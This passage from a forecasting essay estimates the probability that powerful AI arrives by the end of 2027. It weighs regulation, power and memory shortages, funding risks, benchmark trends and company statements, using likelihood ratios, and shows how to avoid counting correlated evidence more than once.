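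Political change could bring regulation sooner. The Democrats won the House in November after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make regulation a top priority. But Trump, who had opposed slowing AI development, can veto bills. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* presents national regulation as more promising than international agreements, though it is fairly pessimistic about both. It also acknowledges that political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. A serious accident in 2027 might have the same effect.

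Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that a law with power to block models passes by September 2027, a one-in-three chance that it then takes effect before the end of the year, and an even chance that it then holds back a leading company for three months. Multiplying these gives roughly a 2.5 percent chance of a delay from legislation. A joint slowdown by the companies, or emergency action by the government, might add another 3 to 5 percent. The total chance of a delay is then about 5 to 8 percent, for both research and release.

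For now, a release mostly depends on the company's own leaders. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let officials withhold approval for a model. Evaluators inside a company can warn the managers or the public, but they can't overrule the managers. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks companies have given these evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. An outsider who reads in 2027 that a model "failed" an outside test should therefore check whether the company has agreed to hold the model back.

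### Power, memory and construction

A finished data center can stand idle because the electricity company hasn't connected it, and a partial connection slows training. For example, a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips needs about 200 megawatts. If only 150 megawatts are available, the owner can run 75,000 of them, and a training run planned for four months takes about 5.3 months. The run would be delayed by three months only if the owner got less than 60 percent of the planned power and had nowhere else to train. Developers can reduce this risk by spreading one training run over several sites, each with its own power supply.

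A memory shortage causes a more gradual delay. An AI chip needs fast memory beside it, so if memory makers can't deliver enough, chipmakers ship fewer complete chips. Suppose a developer starts 2027 with 100,000 chips and plans to install another 100,000 at an even pace during the year. If it gets a quarter fewer than it ordered, it will end December with 175,000, the number it had planned to have by the end of September, so its compute will be three months behind plan. Its models may be less far behind, because METR found that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's acceleration, and researchers can find ways to use the same chips better.

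Memory makers' record profits in 2026 show that the shortage was real. Anthropic paid more and had to rent $5 billion of machines at short notice in one quarter, but it kept up its research, and METR measured the acceleration there during the same period. A shortage on that scale therefore appears to raise costs more than it delays models. Anthropic also has at least seven large suppliers, and most of the machines it rents from SpaceXAI should be running before 2027 begins. There is perhaps a 10 percent chance that a lack of power, memory or buildings delays its research by three months in 2027.

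A shortage of suitable chips can delay a model's release even when training has gone well. The company has to run the model for millions of users, and a larger model needs more memory for every conversation. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov expects this to affect OpenAI more than its main rivals. He argues that Google and Anthropic can serve very large models on Google's Ironwood chips in 2026 and 2027, while OpenAI depends on Nvidia's coming system, Rubin Ultra NVL576. Nvidia has announced that system for 2027, but Nesov expects data center owners to install only a fraction of their eventual total in 2028 and most of it in 2029.

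If he is right, OpenAI could finish a larger model in 2027 but be unable to offer it to everyone. It could still sell the model at a high price to a few customers or use it for its own research. A three-month delay before general release seems 15 percent likely for Anthropic and 25 percent likely for OpenAI. An outsider can look for usage limits and waiting lists, which would show that a company has a working model but too few machines to serve it.

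### When a loss of funding would be felt

Investors had become much more doubtful about AI spending by the end of November. A sell-off in AI shares had pushed the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, into a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10 percent. A forecast for 2027 depends partly on how quickly such doubts could affect an AI laboratory.

A hyperscaler that cancels a planned building will hardly affect models finished in 2027, but one that cancels an order for chips due in April could delay a model within the year. The effect of a failed debt sale also depends on timing. If a data center owner needs to borrow $10 billion to equip a finished building and lenders refuse in March, the machines might be three months late even if the owner finds the money by June. The same refusal in September would come too late to change which models finish training in 2027.

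If a supplier has trouble raising money, a developer with cash can reduce the delay by paying it in advance or renting elsewhere. After its share sale, Anthropic had far more money than it owed for compute over the following year. Its suppliers are more likely to have financing trouble, particularly those that still have to borrow for buildings Anthropic has agreed to rent. A reasonable estimate is that Anthropic has about a 5 percent chance of losing three months of research to financing trouble in 2027. For OpenAI, 10 percent is a better estimate, because its commitments are larger relative to its sales and it may need a successful share listing.

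There is no sign that Anthropic's six-week safety delay made it harder for the company to raise money. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI, though this doesn't prove that investors welcomed it. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

A lack of money could even bring a release forward. A company that can't borrow needs revenue quickly, so its managers would be tempted to sell a finished model sooner and cut the research that won't pay until 2028. If a company short of cash suddenly releases several models in 2027, that doesn't prove its research has sped up.

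## Combine the evidence into a probability and decide what would change it

The outsider starts with a probability taken from the measured trends and the independent forecasts, and then adjusts it for the executive's statement, the company's contracts and market prices. Each adjustment uses a likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

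new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 multiplies those odds by 1.5, giving 0.375. Dividing 0.375 by 1.375 turns the odds back into a probability, about 27 percent.

The order in which someone considers the evidence matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they consider. Someone who starts with a headline about powerful AI in 2027 and then adjusts down for doubts will usually end up with a higher probability than someone who starts with the trends.

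### Counting one belief several times

Suppose Amodei tells investors that powerful AI is near, and they buy Anthropic's shares. Anthropic uses the money to sign a contract with Google, Google orders chips for it, and a chipmaker reports record sales. A newspaper reader sees a forecast, a rising share price, a huge contract, higher capex and a sales record, but all five may come from Amodei's opinion.

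Counting that opinion five times is the most damaging mistake in the procedure. Suppose the outsider starts with a 20 percent belief and has three pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the three are independent, the outsider multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times, and the belief rises to about 46 percent. If the second and third are copies of the first, the outsider should multiply only once, which gives about 27 percent.

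Most real cases lie in between. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much dependence costs. If n equally accurate sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. When the pieces are equally strong, the outsider can raise the ratio to the power of that number:

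| Correlation between the errors | Three pieces are worth | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent pieces | 46% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |

If sources have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, even a hundred of them provide slightly less evidence than two independent ones. So a tenth commentator who has read the same report as the other nine adds almost nothing.

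Whether forecasters share evidence also affects how to combine their probabilities. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Jonathan Baron and colleagues, 2014) argues for moving an average closer to 0 or 100 percent when each forecaster knows something the others don't. Suppose three forecasters all began at 20 percent and now say 40 percent. If each found independent evidence, combining it gives about 83 percent, but if they all read the same document, the combined probability is still 40 percent.

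The forecasts of November 2026 are closer to the second case, because Lifland and colleagues, Cotra and Christiano all responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lorica and The Indian Express described the same assessment. thezvi argued that it mostly confirmed what OpenAI and Anthropic had already said about their pace. A reader who had believed the companies in September should have changed her estimate only a little in November, while one who had dismissed them had good reason to change it a lot.

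Revenue can also be counted twice. In August, the AI Futures Project began using AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate how far AI is from being able to automate coding. An outsider who adopts a forecast made this way and then raises it because Anthropic's sales are growing is using the same evidence again.

To find such overlaps, the outsider can ask whether each new piece of evidence would have existed without the earlier ones. A simple rule is to group the evidence by origin and keep only the strongest piece in each group. This loses a little information, but treating copies as independent evidence would be a larger error.

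The two examples that follow use invented probabilities and weights. They illustrate the method, and readers should substitute their own.

### A modest claim: the best model stays on the trend line

The modest claim is that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will be at or above the trend line at the end of 2027. Epoch AI fitted the line to 13 reasoning models that each had the top score when released. The line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, and at the same slope would reach about 184 a year later.

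This has usually been a losing bet, though it sounds like an even one. In Epoch's data, the best score was below the line at six of the seven quarter-ends from December 2024 to June 2026, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The line rises every day, but the best score rises only when a company releases a better model.

The result can also depend on which Epoch page the judges use. The line stood at 166.3 at the end of September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, but another Epoch page listed it at 167, so the claim would have failed on Lee's page and passed on the other. Lee gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, and a month later Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it 166.

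Epoch has also changed how it calculates the scores and their uncertainty, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. The outsider should therefore write down 184 as a fixed number and name the page and date that will be used to settle the claim. If Epoch later rescales the index, the judges can convert the new scores using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix its units.

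Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November was about 6 points above the line. The best score now needs to rise 10 points in just under 14 months. That is about 9 points a year, slightly more than in the slow year projected earlier and well below the usual 14 or 15. The table lists the claim's chance in a slow year, a year on trend and a fast year, then weights those chances for two readers.

| | Slow year | Year on trend | Fast year | Claim comes true |
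|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching 184 | 20% | 90% | 99% | |
| Weights of a reader with the slow view | 50% | 40% | 10% | 56% |
| Weights of a reader with the fast view | 10% | 40% | 50% | 88% |

Both readers should expect the claim to come true. The choice of view affects the probability most, by 32 points, followed by the starting score. If the jump to 174 came from recalculation and the true starting point is September's 167, the three chances might be 5, 65 and 98 percent. The slow-view reader would then give the claim a 38 percent chance and the fast-view reader 76 percent.

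Amodei's dates and Anthropic's contracts barely change the probability of this claim. Amodei has made no forecast about the index, and companies have already ordered most of the machines that will train the models of 2027. Even a combined likelihood ratio of 1.1 would raise the slow-view reader's probability only from 56 to 58 percent.

A high score is weak evidence of whether a model could replace an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest index scores, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. A model can also be weaker in some areas than its overall score suggests. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

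### A strong claim: powerful AI by 31 December 2027

The strong claim is that a system meeting the written criteria for powerful AI will exist by the deadline. The closest forecast to this claim comes from Lifland and colleagues, who gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. The reader who holds the fast view takes the midpoint, 50 percent.

The reader who takes the slow view starts from Naam's evidence on real research tasks. Based on an extrapolation of OpenAI's figures, AI would miss the deadline even at the fastest doubling time. She allows a 5 percent chance that these figures badly understate what AI can do, or that progress speeds up sharply.

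Some evidence supports starting somewhere between them. A summer update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) raised the estimated pace of progress from 65 to about 75 percent of the scenario's. At that pace, AI would pass the human level around April 2028, a few months too late for 2027. But this calculation predates METR's assessment of Anthropic.

| Step | Fast view | Slow view |
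|---|---|---|
| TED-AI exists before 2028 if nothing delays research | 50% | 5% |
| Allow for delays (× 0.9) | 45% | 4.5% |
| Require the other criteria and acceptable evidence (× 0.6) | 27% | 2.7% |
| Adjust for the company and the markets | 30% | 4% |

The 0.9 accounts for the possible delays discussed in the previous section. Safety problems, shortages, lost funding and government action together give Anthropic roughly a 36 percent chance of losing three months of research. Such a loss would push the arrival past the deadline perhaps three times in ten, which removes about a tenth of the probability. The true reduction could be smaller because a rival might still meet the deadline.

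The 0.6 is a guess at the probability that a TED-AI would also meet the laboratory and copying criteria and leave the judges enough evidence. If the system first worked in December, the judges would have little time to collect that evidence.

For the last row, the outsider can use the ratios from the earlier sections. Amodei's stated dates get 1.2, Anthropic's contracts 1.05, its large research share 1.3, and hyperscaler spending 1.05. Share and bond prices get 1, which leaves the probability unchanged. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. They did so after the company disclosed financial details, not after news about what its models could do.

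The statement, the contracts and the research share all reflect the beliefs of the same managers, so the readers count only the strongest of the three. Multiplying all the ratios would give about 1.72 and raise the fast-view reader's probability to 39 percent. Counting only the strongest gives 1.3 × 1.05, or about 1.37, which the slow-view reader uses. The fast-view reader has already counted some of the evidence from inside Anthropic, because Lifland and colleagues used METR's findings and the company's own data on how much of its research AI does. She uses the square root of 1.37, about 1.17, to count the evidence at half strength.

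The starting view again matters most, since the two readers' results differ by 26 points. Within the fast view, moving the initial 50 percent to 35 or 65 changes the result from 30 percent to 21 or 39 percent. Changing the 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 gives 20 or 40 percent. Ignoring every interview, contract and share price lowers the result only to 27 percent. An outsider would therefore improve the estimate more by studying OpenAI's task data, or deciding how strictly to read Amodei's definition, than by listening to another interview.

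A reader who can't choose between the views can give each a weight. Equal weights make the probability about 17 percent. New data should change the weights as well as the estimates. Suppose OpenAI publishes new figures for real tasks in the spring. Suppose also that the chance of strong growth is 70 percent if the fast view is right and 20 percent if the slow view is. If OpenAI reports strong growth, the weight on the fast view rises from 50 to 78 percent and the overall probability rises to 24 percent. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 27 percent and the probability falls to 11 percent.

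### When talk and spending disagree

Talk and spending depend on each other, so the outsider should judge them as a pair. The outsider estimates how often each combination would occur if powerful AI were going to arrive by the deadline, and how often if it weren't:

| Pattern | If it arrives | If it doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold talk, heavy spending | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| Bold talk, cautious spending | 30% | 30% | 1 |
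| Cautious talk, heavy spending | 15% | 18% | 0.8 |
| Cautious talk, cautious spending | 5% | 12% | 0.4 |

In February 2026, Anthropic talked boldly but spent cautiously. As Amodei's argument with Patel showed, this is better evidence of doubt about when revenue will arrive than of doubt about the technology. Musk's decision to rent out his machines is harder to explain this way, because he already owned them and didn't need to risk a new order. His decision therefore counts more heavily against his predicted dates.

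Meta is the clearest example of cautious talk and heavy spending. Despite Zuckerberg's July remark about slow progress on agents, Meta kept its capex guidance above $130 billion, and by late October it was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale, Cyprus Mail reported. A company can spend this much because it fears falling behind, because AI already improves its advertising, or because it expects powerful AI in the 2030s. The spending suggests that AI will be valuable at some point. Zuckerberg's remark is better evidence about 2027, and it slightly favours a later date.

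Bold claims and heavy spending, as at OpenAI, suggest that managers mean what they say, but they can still be wrong, as the telecom companies were in the late 1990s. If suppliers and lenders have financed most of the purchases, 1.1 is a fairer ratio than 1.25.

No leading AI company is currently cautious in both its public statements and its spending. If one became so, that would be the most informative pattern in the table, because the company would be giving up both attention and capacity.

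A change in how a company invests is usually more revealing than its existing pattern. If Anthropic used its own cash in 2027 to sign contracts it couldn't cancel, and they were so large that they only made sense with sales several times their present level, its managers would have become much more confident about revenue. This should raise a probability estimate for 2029 more than one for 2027.

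### What to watch in 2027

The table lists observations that should change the estimated probability of powerful AI by the end of 2027, with a rough likelihood ratio for each. Starting from 17 percent, a ratio of 1.5 raises the estimate to about 24 percent, and a ratio of 0.5 lowers it to about 9 percent.

| When | What to check | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| When published | Anthropic's own report on its pace | 2.5 times the old rate or more, with METR's agreement: 1.3 | 1.3 times or less: 0.7 |
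| January to March | Anthropic's postponed pretraining | Starts in January: 1.05 | Hasn't started by April: 0.8 |
| Around February | Alphabet's capex guidance for 2027 | Above $301 billion: 1.05 | Below $206 billion: 0.95 |
| Early 2027 | Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue | Above $27 billion: 1.05 | Below $20 billion: 0.95 |
| From March | SpaceXAI's leases to Anthropic | SpaceXAI takes the machines back to train its own models: 1.1 | Anthropic leaves and doesn't replace them: 0.9 |
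| By the end of June | METR's 80% horizon, on a set of longer tasks | Above 28 hours: 1.5 | Below 10 hours: 0.5 |
| By the end of June | OpenAI's data on real research tasks | Task length at least four times October's: 1.6 | Little growth: 0.6 |
| By the end of June | Epoch's test of real work | A model meets the employee standard: 1.4 | None does: 0.8 |
| End of June | Powerful AI itself | Judges confirm it: claim settled | It hasn't arrived: 0.8 |
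| Before OpenAI's listing | Payments that OpenAI can't cancel | Several times its revenue for 2028: 1.1 | Within its current revenue: 0.95 |

The thresholds for METR's horizon are calculated back from the test for long projects, which requires an 80% horizon of 80 hours by December. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would need to reach about 28 hours by the end of June. If it were still below 10 hours then, it would have to double at least every two months, faster than any rate METR has estimated.

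The ratio of 0.8 for June is based on the assumption that a fifth of the fast view's probability falls in the first half of the year. The ratio would be closer to 1 for someone who expected powerful AI mostly in November, and lower for someone who expected it in March.

Anthropic's fourth-quarter sales would total about $20 billion if they stayed at October's rate, or about $23 billion if they kept growing as fast as they did in October. Only a result well outside that range would be a surprise. Even then, a fall in sales could result from Anthropic enforcing its rules. Asianet Newsable points out that some revenue comes from developers who use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice Anthropic has tried to limit.

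The outsider should give operating profit more weight than net profit in these reports. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion, mainly because bonds that holders can convert into its shares rose in value. The outsider should give later quarterly reports the same small ratios as the first, unless they reveal new contracts or a large change in the share of compute that goes to research.

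Anthropic may announce that it has reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which would make headlines but should hardly move the estimate. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, and an announcement that many people expect deserves a ratio of only about 1.05. A detailed finding that the company is still below the threshold would be more surprising and could justify a ratio of 0.8. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic's report on its own pace would cover this question "in the coming weeks," so the outsider should count the announcement and the report as one piece of evidence.

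Several rows of the table overlap in the same way. A single new model may improve both METR's horizon and the result on Epoch's test, and neither is likely to improve without one. Suppose a reader whose estimate is 17 percent learns in June that METR's horizon is below 10 hours, no model has passed Epoch's test and powerful AI hasn't arrived. Applying all three ratios would lower her estimate to about 6 percent. But a system that fails at ten-hour tasks would probably fail the other two tests, so she should apply only the 0.5 ratio, which gives about 9 percent.
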